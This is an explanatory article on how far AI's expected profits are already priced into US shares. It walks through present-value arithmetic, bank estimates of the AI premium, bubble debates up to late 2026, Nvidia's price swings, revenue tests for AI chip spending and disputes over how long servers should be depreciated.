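# How much of AI's expected economic payoff is already priced into stock markets?

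## What does “priced in” mean, and how have AI shares moved since 2022?

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. News is "priced in" when investors have already bought or sold in expectation of it, so the price barely changes when the event happens. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, investors have bid up the shares of companies that make AI chips, run data centres or sell AI models. Goldman Sachs estimated that the market value of AI-related companies (share price times number of shares) had risen by about $19 trillion by late 2025. The AI premium is the part of a company's market value that exists because investors expect profits from AI. Judging whether the premium is too large or too small requires converting market value into a yearly flow of money to shareholders.

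### From payouts to a price

A dollar that arrives next year is worth less than a dollar today, because its owner has to wait and might never get it. The discount rate measures how much less. At 8%, $1.08 next year has a present value of $1. A share brings its owner a long series of payouts, as dividends or as share buybacks, and the price that makes sense for it is the present value of them all. If payouts grow at a constant rate, each term in that sum is the previous one multiplied by (1 + growth rate) / (1 + discount rate), and the endless series adds up to something short:

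price = next year's payout / (discount rate − growth rate)

The formula works only if the discount rate is the higher of the two. Otherwise the sum is infinite.

Suppose that hopes for AI add $1 trillion to the market value of a group of companies, that investors require a return of 8% a year, and that payouts grow by 3% a year. To justify that value, the companies have to pay out an extra $50 billion next year, which is $1 trillion times the 5% gap between the two rates, and that extra payout has to keep growing by 3% a year forever. If the payouts start five years later, the first has to be about $73 billion, because the $1 trillion must first compound at 8% for five years, to $1.47 trillion. Companies that can pass a quarter of their revenue on to shareholders need $200 billion of new revenue to pay out an extra $50 billion.

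Small changes in the rates have a large effect on value. At a discount rate of 9% instead of 8%, the same $50 billion a year is worth only $833 billion, although nothing about AI has changed. In mid-2023, Goldman Sachs analysts calculated that a rise of 0.3 percentage points in interest rates would cancel the whole gain they expected AI to bring to the S&P 500, the index of 500 large US companies.

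### Gains to the economy and gains to shareholders

AI could make a country much richer without making its shareholders proportionally richer. The same Goldman Sachs analysts used their economists' estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 16% more output per hour of work. In their dividend discount model, a more elaborate version of the formula above, this raised the growth of S&P 500 earnings per share over twenty years from 4.9% to 5.4% a year. Earnings would then be about 10% higher after twenty years than without the AI boost, and the index's fair value today would be 9% higher. In other productivity scenarios, the increase in fair value ranged from 5% to 14%.

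Customers can keep much of the rest. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, the firms compete on price and their clients keep the savings. Companies that sell AI also compete with one another on price. Workers may get a share through higher wages, and governments through taxes. The Goldman analysts took this risk to profits seriously because US profits were already high relative to national income, while wages were near a historical low.

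Some winners are also missing from any index of US shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was private until it listed on 19 November 2026. Amazon and Alphabet owned stakes in it, however, so their shareholders had some indirect exposure to its value. The memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix trade in Seoul.

History is little help in guessing the split. Goldman Sachs found that differences in productivity growth between five-year periods accounted for only 1% of the differences in S&P 500 returns. This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because investors who expect a productivity boom will buy before it shows up in the statistics. The timing has also varied. US shares seem to have reflected electricity only after its productivity boom, but during the personal computer and early internet boom they rose by 26% a year from 1994 to 1999.

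### A price is an average

Nobody knows how large AI profits will be, so investors weigh the possibilities. Suppose they see a 20% chance that those profits are worth $5 trillion today and an 80% chance that they are worth nothing. The premium is then roughly $1 trillion, though cautious investors would pay somewhat less. If the 20% chance falls to 15%, the premium shrinks by a quarter, even if chip sales have not fallen. Because the premium is an average that matches neither outcome, a later crash or boom would not prove that the original price was wrong.

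On 27 January 2025, something similar happened to Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came near OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on the US stock market up to then. At the rates in the example above, that is equivalent to losing a stream of payouts that starts at $29 billion a year and grows forever. Nvidia's current earnings had not changed, and a month later the company reported quarterly revenue of $39.3 billion, up 78% from a year earlier.

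The sellers reasoned that if good models need far fewer chips, AI companies will buy fewer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered with the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines raised Britain's coal consumption because people found more uses for cheaper power. The two sides disagreed about how strongly demand for AI responds to its price. If the computing needed for a task halves and people run more than twice as many tasks, spending on chips goes up.

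Nvidia regained almost 9% the next day, fell again in the spring when new US tariffs hit the whole market, and passed its January record in late June. By the end of October 2025 it was worth $5 trillion. The recovery is only weak evidence for Nadella's reading, because nobody can observe how many chips the AI companies would have bought if models had stayed expensive.

On 20 November 2026 Nvidia's shares had their worst day since 27 January 2025 (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*), closing 14% down. That month, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue 103% above the previous year's (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*). This example is less clear-cut than the DeepSeek selloff because the US securities regulator was reportedly examining Nvidia's accounting, which gave investors a reason to doubt its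 reported earnings as well as its future ones.

### Opinion from 2023 to the end of 2026

The 2023 rally began in May, when Nvidia forecast $11 billion of revenue for the coming quarter. Analysts had expected about $7 billion, and the shares rose by roughly a quarter in a day. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had declared "the iPhone moment of AI" in March. By June, more than half of the fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey named large technology companies as the most crowded trade, meaning the position they thought too many others shared. The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were worried about other things that spring, mainly inflation and the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. Goldman Sachs analysts judged optimism about the whole index to be ordinary, but they thought the valuations of the largest AI beneficiaries resembled those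 of the dot-com boom, the surge in internet shares that collapsed in 2000.

By the autumn of 2025 talk of an AI bubble was widespread. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in August that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also called it the most important thing to happen in a very long time. In Bank of America's October survey 54% of fund managers said that AI shares were in a bubble. A month later 45% called an AI bubble the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. Huang disagreed on Nvidia's November earnings call, saying that the company saw something very different from a bubble. Both men stood to gain from investors' enthusiasm, because Nvidia was selling AI chips and Altman was raising money to buy them, so Altman's admission deserves a little more weight than Huang's denial.

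On 8 October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share valuations were stretched and that markets were "particularly exposed should expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). On 14 October the IMF said that, according to its valuation models, prices of risky assets were "well above fundamentals" (quoted in Profit by Pakistan Today, *IMF warns of rising odds of ‘disorderly’ global market correction*). It also found the US market more concentrated in a few companies than in the dot-com period, as reported in The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). In December the Bank of England described US valuations as "close to the most stretched they have been since the dot-com bubble" (quoted in Commons, 2025, *BOE Sees Increased Financial Stability Risks*).

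None of this helped investors decide when to sell. The S&P 500 was at about 6,750 on the day of the October warning. It closed 16% higher at its record a year later, and was still around 6,900 at the low point on 20 November 2026. But the Bank's statement was conditional, and it holds up better as a claim about how sensitive prices are to confidence. When most of a price depends on distant profits, a modest loss of confidence in those profits can lower it a lot.

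Share prices fell in early 2026, but the IMF attributed the decline to war in the Middle East and the jump in energy prices. By May the rally had resumed, and strategists were debating which year of the dot-com boom it most resembled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, reported two views. Julian Emanuel of the investment firm Evercore ISI thought it felt like 1999, with Uber drivers talking about AI shares, while the fund manager Dan Niles preferred 1997, which would leave years to run. The market's gains and valuations fit 1997 better. The Nasdaq-100, an index heavy with technology companies, had gained about 140% since ChatGPT's release, compared with 1,090% between the stock market debut of the browser company Netscape and the peak of March 2000. Technology shares cost about 25 times forward earnings (the profits expected over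 the next twelve months), compared with 58 times in 2000. Because 58 times earnings proved disastrously high, the lower multiple shows only that the earlier boom was more extreme.

In July, 80% of the fund managers named chip shares as the most crowded trade, a record for any answer to that question, and in August they cut their cash to 3.5% of assets. The Bank of England reported in July that AI valuations had become "more stretched" (AJ Bell, *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, 2026) and that investors were using much more borrowed money to buy shares (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

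The peak came on 6 October 2026, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,818.93, the Nasdaq Composite closed at 27,599.79 and Nvidia's market value approached $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, said that demand for computing still exceeded supply. The record was narrow, though. Rao's *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (2026) reports that gains at AI companies outweighed declines in finance, health care and consumer businesses.

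Bank of America surveyed 161 fund managers, who together managed $453 billion, that week, from 2 to 8 October. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports the results in *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). About 45% of the managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. Yet the share holding more technology than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 37 percentage points, the widest margin since August 2020. Some of those who expected a bubble evidently meant to hold technology shares while prices rose.

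Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said on 1 October that "Not everybody always wins" (Dina, 2026). On 13 October the IMF named an AI-driven market correction as one of three rising risks, along with higher government bond yields and cyberattacks. The IMF reasoned that the companies driving the boom had enjoyed exceptional earnings growth, and that prices would drop if investment and profitability faltered (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026).

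By then prices were already slipping as investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, and in November a scandal at Nvidia added to the fall. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that fund managers' margin in favour of technology fell from 37 points to 12 in the November survey, the sharpest cut since 2006. The survey was published three days before the low of 20 November. In it, 34% of managers named an AI bubble as the top risk, up from 23% in October, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Bank of America* (2026).

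Fewer managers feared a bubble when share prices were at their record than a year earlier, in November 2025, when prices were lower and 45% did. The fear returned after prices had begun to fall. In October, more managers had worried about a surge in bond yields than about a bubble. The survey therefore seems to reflect managers' mood more than whether AI shares are too expensive.

On 9 November, Bailey warned that markets might be overvaluing the returns from AI and that profits might arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). At a discount rate of 8%, a five-year delay removes about a third of the present value of the same payouts. On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn among the causes of volatile markets.

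Shares have since recovered part of the loss. On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 and the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187.18, according to preliminary figures in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), which leaves them 6.7% and 12.4% below their October records. Whether shares are now cheap depends on the measure. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) pointed out on 20 November that forward price-earnings ratios, which rely on analysts' profit forecasts, had fallen a long way, especially for the seven largest technology companies, while the ratio of S&P 500 prices to average real earnings over the past ten years remained very high.

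## How much AI value do the banks find in share prices?

Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan have each published views on AI's value to shareholders, and Goldman's comes closest to measuring the AI premium. In November 2025 its analysts Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang estimated that the present value of what US companies could earn from AI was $8 trillion, while the market value of AI-related companies had risen by over $19 trillion since ChatGPT's release (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*). By July 2026 the figures had grown to about $9 trillion and $27 trillion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026). If AI caused the whole rise, investors were paying about three dollars for every dollar of the present value of AI profits in Goldman's central estimate.

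### Where the $8 trillion comes from

Another Goldman team, under the economist Joseph Briggs, had produced the $8 trillion estimate a month earlier to show that companies were not spending too much on AI. Edwards's *Don't fear the AI bubble* (2025) reports that the team thought anything from $5 trillion to $19 trillion was plausible. The team started from productivity, which it expected AI to raise by 15% once companies had fully adopted it. It allowed ten years for that, according to Quartz's *Goldman Sachs says the AI gold rush has barely begun*. eWEEK's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* (2025) gives the team's estimate of the total gain to the US economy as $20 trillion, of which $8 trillion was capital income, so the capital share is 40%.

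Wilson and Chang also estimated the value from corporate profits. *Is the market overestimating AI?* (Zhao, 2025) explains that profits end up about 15% higher permanently if AI does not permanently displace workers and profits keep their share of the economy. Share prices should rise by less than 15%, because the extra profits take years to arrive. The S&P 500 was worth about $55 trillion in autumn 2025, so a 15% rise would be roughly $8 trillion. The 9% gain that Goldman's analysts had calculated in 2023 would be about $5 trillion, the bottom of Briggs's range. All these figures rest on the same productivity forecast, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

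Briggs's team compared the $8 trillion with planned investment, which suggests that the figure is income before subtracting the cost of the chips and data centres needed to earn it. Shareholders own only what remains after those costs. Some of this spending stays among AI companies, because Microsoft's spending on chips is Nvidia's revenue, but much of it goes to builders, power companies and foreign manufacturers. In this respect, Goldman's comparison probably makes share prices look more justified than they are.

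### What the $27 trillion contains

Other features of the comparison make share prices look more excessive than they are. Wilson and Chang point out that AI did not cause the whole $27 trillion rise, because the hyperscalers also have large businesses that have little to do with AI. Shares also tend to gain value over time without any new technology. At 8% a year, shares worth $10 trillion in November 2022 would have gained about $3 trillion by July 2026. The rise is also measured from a low starting point, because technology shares had fallen steeply during 2022. Finally, Briggs's estimate starts from US productivity, although AI companies sell worldwide.

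Leaving out the hyperscalers does not close the gap. By November 2025, the chip companies and the private AI developers had gained a combined $8 trillion or more, which Wilson and Chang thought could more plausibly be credited to AI alone. The three largest private developers accounted for almost $1 trillion of that.

Wilson and Chang named two mistakes that could lead investors to overpay even when the technology is real. One is adding up forecasts that cannot all come true. For example, a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer may each have a believable plan, but together the plans require more money than customers will spend. The other is treating early profits as permanent when competitors are likely to erode them. By July they wrote that reconciling market value with their estimate "needs increasingly optimistic assumptions". The most credible of these assumptions was that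 AI companies would capture an unusually large share of all profits.

Goldman Sachs expected markets to stay optimistic for as long as the economy and AI investment held up, and did not conclude that shares were about to fall (*Goldman Sachs says most of the AI boom may already be priced*, 2025).

The autumn 2026 selloff was much smaller than the July gap between AI companies' gain since 2022 and Goldman's $9 trillion figure. Nvidia's fall between 6 October and 20 November erased about $2.8 trillion. AI companies would have had to lose $18 trillion from their July level, more than six times as much, to close the gap.

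Goldman also warned in September 2025 that a major slowdown in AI investment could cut the S&P 500's price-earnings ratio by up to 20% (Edwards, 2025, *When AI's 'inevitable slowdown' comes it could tank S&P 500's valuation multiple*). A 20% cut would have erased about $11 trillion in market value if earnings had stayed the same. That figure is a rough measure of how much of the premium depends on confidence in continued AI spending. The loss would be larger if earnings also fell, which is likely when chip makers lose orders.

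### How far the assumptions move the answer

A simple version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on the assumed gain in GDP. If a US economy of $30 trillion grows by 3% a year, GDP will be about $40 trillion in ten years. If AI makes the economy 1% larger from then on, the gain is $403 billion a year, of which a 40% capital share gives owners of capital $161 billion. At a discount rate of 8%, the present-value formula gives a value of $3.2 trillion in ten years' time, or $1.5 trillion today. A 15% gain would be worth fifteen times as much, or about $22 trillion.

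Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise GDP by roughly 1%. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of the tasks in the economy, that companies would find it profitable to use AI for under a quarter of those within ten years, and that it would make those tasks about 14% cheaper. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%, and extra investment brings the rise in GDP to about 1%. Acemoglu took the cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, so his estimate is now dated. Briggs addressed this debate in a Goldman report that Nathan and Grimberg (2024) edited.

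Forecasts from 2025 still differed widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Economists at the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, expected AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth over a decade. The table below applies the same calculation to each estimate, treating a rise in labour productivity as an equal rise in GDP.

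| Estimate | Gain after ten years | Present value of extra capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | about 1% | $1.5 trillion |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% | $2.2 trillion |
| OECD, 2025, low case | 4% | $6 trillion |
| OECD, 2025, high case | 14% | $21 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | 15% | $22 trillion |

Goldman itself valued a 15% gain at $8 trillion, not $22 trillion. It could have used a higher discount rate, since the gain in the last row is also worth $8 trillion at a little over 12%. It could also have counted fewer years of gains. *Goldman Sachs says most of the AI boom may already be priced* reports that the analysts gave no time period, while investingLive (2025) reports 10 to 15 years. At a discount rate of 8%, gains that build up evenly over ten years are worth about $7 trillion if the calculation stops there, and $12 trillion if it runs for five more years. A limit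 of 10 to 15 years would therefore fit the $8 trillion. But Wilson and Chang describe the rise in profits as permanent, so the 10 to 15 years may refer only to how long adoption takes.

Owners of AI shares can expect only part of the $22 trillion, because the 40% capital share includes the income of landlords, lenders and private businesses, most of it before tax. The figure therefore does not show that AI shares were cheap in July 2026.

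That share could grow, which would help shareholders even if AI did little for GDP. The investment manager PIMCO imagined an AI industry with 4.9 billion monthly users who each bring in $20 a month, or about $1.2 trillion a year. If businesses paid for this entirely from savings on labour, workers' share of national income would have to fall by four percentage points. In the calculation above, a lasting shift of that size after ten years is worth about $15 trillion to owners of capital. Goldman's baseline has no such shift, but Wilson and Chang think share prices now depend on the profit share continuing to rise.

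### Morgan Stanley's $920 billion

In August 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that S&P 500 companies would gain a net $920 billion a year from fully adopting AI, through lower costs and additional revenue. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025) attributes $490 billion of this to AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, and $430 billion to robots and other machines. The bank estimated that the annual benefit would add $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the index's market value, or 24% to 29% of its value at the time.

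The $920 billion is probably before tax, since *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year* (Lichtenberg, 2025) puts it at 28% of the index's expected pre-tax earnings for 2026. After the 21% federal tax on profits, $727 billion would remain. The extra market value is 18 to 22 times that amount, which is an ordinary range of price-earnings ratios for US shares, so the bank may have allowed for tax when it converted the benefit into market value.

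Morgan Stanley's estimated benefit equals 41% of what S&P 500 companies spend on pay, though the bank had enough data for only about 90% of the index. Stephen Byrd, the bank's head of thematic research, said that the gains would probably take many years and that some companies might never fully adopt AI. He also thought rapid progress could push the gains above the forecast.

Morgan Stanley did not calculate how much of this value share prices already reflected. In its estimate, food and general retail, property management and transport gain most, with potential benefits exceeding a year's expected earnings. Chip and hardware makers gain least because they spend little on labour relative to their profits, but chip makers had accounted for much of the actual rise in market value. Investors could therefore have overpaid for Nvidia and underpaid for retailers.

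The retailers' gains have yet to appear. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that in October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the large technology companies. One possible explanation is that adoption takes many years. Another is that competition has forced companies to pass the savings on to customers, in which case Morgan Stanley's figure overstates what shareholders receive.

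### JPMorgan's case for high prices

In November 2025 Dubravko Lakos-Bujas, JPMorgan's head of global markets strategy, described high price-earnings ratios as "correctly anticipating above-trend earnings growth" and an AI investment boom. According to Wealth Professional's *Can an AI “supercycle” really drive the S&P 500 to 7,500?*, he expected S&P 500 earnings to grow by 13–15% a year for at least two years, and the index to reach 7,500 by the end of 2026. His assessment covers the whole index and gives no dollar estimate of the AI premium.

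Earnings then grew much faster than that. Ro (2026), in *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market*, puts expected growth for 2026 at about 34%. But on 4 December the index was only about 8% higher than when Lakos-Bujas made the forecast, so investors were paying roughly a fifth less for each dollar of annual earnings, which was less than the forecast required. Strategists at the French bank Societe Generale blamed higher bond yields, a stronger dollar and higher oil prices. Ro adds that investors doubted that earnings would grow as fast as analysts predicted.

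Others at JPMorgan were more cautious. In the same month, a group of its analysts worried that AI would repeat the dot-com boom and bust, when companies spent heavily "without a clear understanding of how the adoption curve would play out". Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, told the BBC in October 2025 that he was far more worried than most about a serious fall in share prices. He thought AI would pay off overall, as cars and television had, although most people who invested in those industries did badly. Michael Cembalest, a strategist in the bank's asset management business, calculated in September 2025 that AI-related shares had supplied 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release and 80% of its earnings growth. Those figures support Lakos-Bujas to some extent, because the companies that produced most of the returns also produced most of the earnings growth, but they also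 show that the index depended on few companies.

### Why a price target is not an estimate of the AI premium

Ma (2026) reports in *Stock market correction?* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley both expect the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 8,700. JPMorgan expects 8,200. Those targets are 19% and 12% above the close on 4 December 2026.

Strategists usually set an index target by multiplying expected earnings by the price-earnings ratio they think investors will pay. JPMorgan expects earnings of $430 per share of the index and uses a ratio of 19, which gives about 8,200. Morgan Stanley expects $420 but has a higher target, equal to almost 21 times earnings. Bank of America also expects $420, and its target is 7,800. The banks' forecasts for next year's earnings are close, so most of the difference between their targets comes from the ratios they expect. Those ratios depend on interest rates, inflation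 and confidence as well as on AI.

A bank can also change its view of AI's long-run value without changing its target. In May 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its target for the end of that year from 7,600 to 8,000 because it had raised its earnings estimates. It now expects earnings growth to slow from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Flags Sharp Slowdown In US Corporate Profits* (2026). Productivity gains from AI supply little of this growth. In late 2025 Goldman forecast that they would contribute 0.4 percentage points of earnings growth in 2026 and 1.5 points in 2027, according to LongPort.

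Goldman can therefore expect shares to rise next year and still think investors have overpaid for AI. Its strategists forecast below-average returns from US shares over ten years, and investingLive cites the AI gains already in prices as a key reason.

### Which disagreements are real

Morgan Stanley's estimate of $13–16 trillion is close to Goldman's $9 trillion after adjusting for the time adoption may take. Morgan Stanley values the benefits as if full adoption had already happened. If adoption takes ten years and the benefits grow by 3% a year in the meantime, its estimate is worth $8–10 trillion today at a discount rate of 8%. The match is partly a coincidence, because almost half of Morgan Stanley's benefit comes from robots and similar machines, while Goldman's estimate is for generative AI.

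The two banks differ over who will earn the money. Morgan Stanley estimates that the companies that buy AI will keep $920 billion a year. On Goldman's figures, the share prices of July 2026 make sense only if the companies that sell AI take an unusually large part of the gains. A retailer that saves $100 million on staff and pays $80 million of it for AI would have only $20 million left for its own shareholders. Buyers and sellers of AI can both do well only if the total gain is very large or if workers' share of income falls.

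JPMorgan's optimism and Goldman's warning are easier to reconcile because Lakos-Bujas looked two years ahead, while Wilson and Chang added up profits over a much longer period. Earnings can beat every forecast until 2027 and still total less over that longer period than investors paid for them. The two views conflict only if Lakos-Bujas expects the growth to last well beyond those two years.

Forecasters disagree most about productivity. The 2025 forecasts of what AI will add to GDP within ten years differ by a factor of ten, while the targets Ro collected for the end of 2027 range from 7,800 to 9,000, a difference of about 15%.

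## Will the profits behind AI share prices last?

US share prices rose in 2026 because expected earnings rose even faster. In the year to mid-November, the S&P 500 gained 10.9% while its price-earnings ratio fell 17.4%, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Expected earnings must therefore have grown by about 34% (1.109 / 0.826). In the extreme case of chip makers, analysts more than doubled their earnings forecasts between January and 10 November, but the shares rose only 11%, so investors were paying about half as much per dollar of expected earnings as in January.

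Sceptics therefore need a different argument from the one that fitted 2000, when shares were in a valuation bubble, meaning that prices were too high relative to earnings. They now have to argue that there is an earnings bubble, in which prices are in line with earnings but the earnings will not last. Wilson and Chang, who compared AI companies' $27 trillion gain with $9 trillion of AI profits, wrote in July that a pure valuation bubble seemed less likely than in the late 1990s but that the risk of an earnings bubble might be growing (Goldman Sachs). Much of the profit that justifies share prices comes from AI spending itself, and they thought investors might be overestimating what suppliers will earn more than two or three years from now.

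A share with a low price-earnings ratio can still be overpriced if earnings later fall, as Nvidia shows. On 5 November 2026 the television host Jim Cramer called its shares a bargain at under 12 times next year's earnings, as Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*. The shares had closed at about $182, which implies expected earnings of a little over $15 a share. If Nvidia earns $15 a share for three years and pays it all out, those payouts are worth $39 today to investors who require a return of 8%. If earnings then drop to $5 and grow by 3% a year, the later payouts are worth $79 today, so a fair price is $118 and the shares are 54% too expensive. To justify $182, earnings have to settle at about $9 instead, so investors were already allowing for a large fall in Nvidia's profits, but not for a collapse.

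Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in its next financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments are better evidence of confidence than a forecast, because Nvidia will lose money on them if customers stop ordering.

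### The dot-com comparison

Wilson and Chang name four warning signs from the late 1990s: a long period of unusually high investment, falling profit margins, rising corporate borrowing and a widening current account deficit (a country paying more to the rest of the world than it receives). In July 2026 only the first was present. Technology investment had passed its 1990s peak as a share of GDP, though the boom had not lasted as long. Profit margins had risen, company finances were steady because profits had largely kept up with investment, and the current account deficit was shrinking.

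Traces of two more of Goldman's signs have since appeared at individual AI companies. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to slip from about 75% to 71–72%. Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public, spending more cash than it took in, according to Chase's *Is it all one big AI trade?* (2026). *AI交易继续失速！“巴菲特们”已转向美股非科技股板块* (后, 2026) reports that Meta's shares dropped in October after it announced more AI spending and a sale of new shares, and that investors worried about the debt and shares that Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave were selling. Goldman's signs describe the whole corporate sector, so these cases do not overturn its July assessment.

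High margins are also weak evidence against an earnings bubble, because profits are exceptionally high in any such bubble. Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, has long argued that paying a high multiple for record profits is double-counting, because competition usually pulls margins back down. In 2024 he added that investors tend to price in a new technology's distant potential immediately, which produces a bubble even if the technology succeeds. Amazon's shares, for example, fell 92% after the dot-com peak, but the company went on to dominate online shopping.

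Part of Grantham's objection no longer applies, because investors have stopped paying a high multiple for chip makers' record profits. Multiples shrank during 2026, and on 10 November chip makers' shares traded at 12.7 times expected earnings. His timing has also been poor. In January 2022 he predicted that the S&P 500 would fall to about 2,500, but it bottomed out near 3,600 and has since doubled.

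Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, was less sure that AI was a bubble when he wrote about it in December 2025. He worried mainly about debt, because it suits projects with predictable income and nobody could predict the income from AI. He advised investors neither to bet everything on AI nor to stay out of it.

Optimists reply that spending can slow without a crash. Steve Chiavarone of the fund manager Federated Hermes argues that a modest pullback in building data centres would give cash flows time to catch up (Ma). Skanda Amarnath, who runs the research group Employ America, doubts that a pullback would stay modest. He calls AI investment "on or off" and points out that AI-sensitive spending is close to 8% of US GDP, too much for housing or another sector to replace quickly.

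### How much revenue do the chips need?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, devised a test of whether AI spending can pay for itself. He took Nvidia's yearly revenue from data centre chips and doubled it, because chips are about half the cost of owning a data centre and the rest goes on buildings, electricity and other equipment. He then doubled the result, assuming that companies using the chips need a 50% gross margin. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026, equivalent to $430 billion a year, which adds a third row to Cahn's series.

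| Date | Nvidia's chip revenue, yearly rate | Full data centre cost | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Late 2026 | $430 billion | $861 billion | $1.7 trillion |

The result moves fast. Data centre revenue of $89.0 billion in the previous quarter, from Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026), would have given $1.4 trillion.

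A year's chips can earn Cahn's figure over their whole working life, though people often compare it with a single year of AI sales. If they last five years, the chips of late 2026 have to bring in about $344 billion a year. Older chips must bring in revenue too, and if Nvidia kept selling at the present rate for five years, all the chips then in use would have to bring in the full $1.7 trillion every year.

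Actual revenue is far lower but growing quickly. Chase cites reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in about six months, and that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion at the end of 2025. Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue would count some money twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI pay them for computing. Even if OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic by July, their combined annualized revenue would have been 27% of the $344 billion. Another fivefold rise would take Anthropic alone to about $235 billion.

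Cahn's test leaves out some income, which makes the gap look too large. Meta and Google use AI chips to choose advertisements and improve search results, and the extra money appears as advertising revenue. The test also leaves out the cost of AMD's rival chips and of the chips Google and Amazon design themselves, which makes the gap look too small.

In November 2025, JPMorgan analysts estimated that AI investment through 2030, which they expected to reach about $5 trillion, would need $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to return 10%. That is about $35 a month from every iPhone user. The $650 billion figure now looks low. Goldman Sachs expects global AI investment of $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Companies would then spend more than half of JPMorgan's total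 in those two years. Also, a 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves only $150 billion of the annual revenue for electricity, staff and replacement chips.

### How long do chips stay useful?

When a cloud company buys $100 billion of servers, its suppliers record $100 billion of revenue straight away, but the company spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the servers. This expense, called depreciation, is $16.7 billion a year if the servers are expected to last six years and $33.3 billion a year if they are expected to last three. The company pays the same cash either way, but using six years raises its reported profit by $16.7 billion in each of the first three years, or $13 billion after tax at 21%. Hyperscalers' shares cost 21.4 times expected earnings on 10 November, so investors who didn't adjust for the longer period would add about $280 billion to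 the company's market value.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation. He thought AI chips stayed useful for two or three years, and estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His fund had disclosed a bet against Nvidia, so he stood to gain if others agreed.

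Nvidia replied that its customers use chips for four to six years. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100 chips, launched in 2020, were still running at full capacity. CoreWeave reported that when a contract for a batch of H100 chips ended, it leased them out again at 95% of the original price. Among the hyperscalers, Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five in early 2025 because AI technology was changing so fast, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

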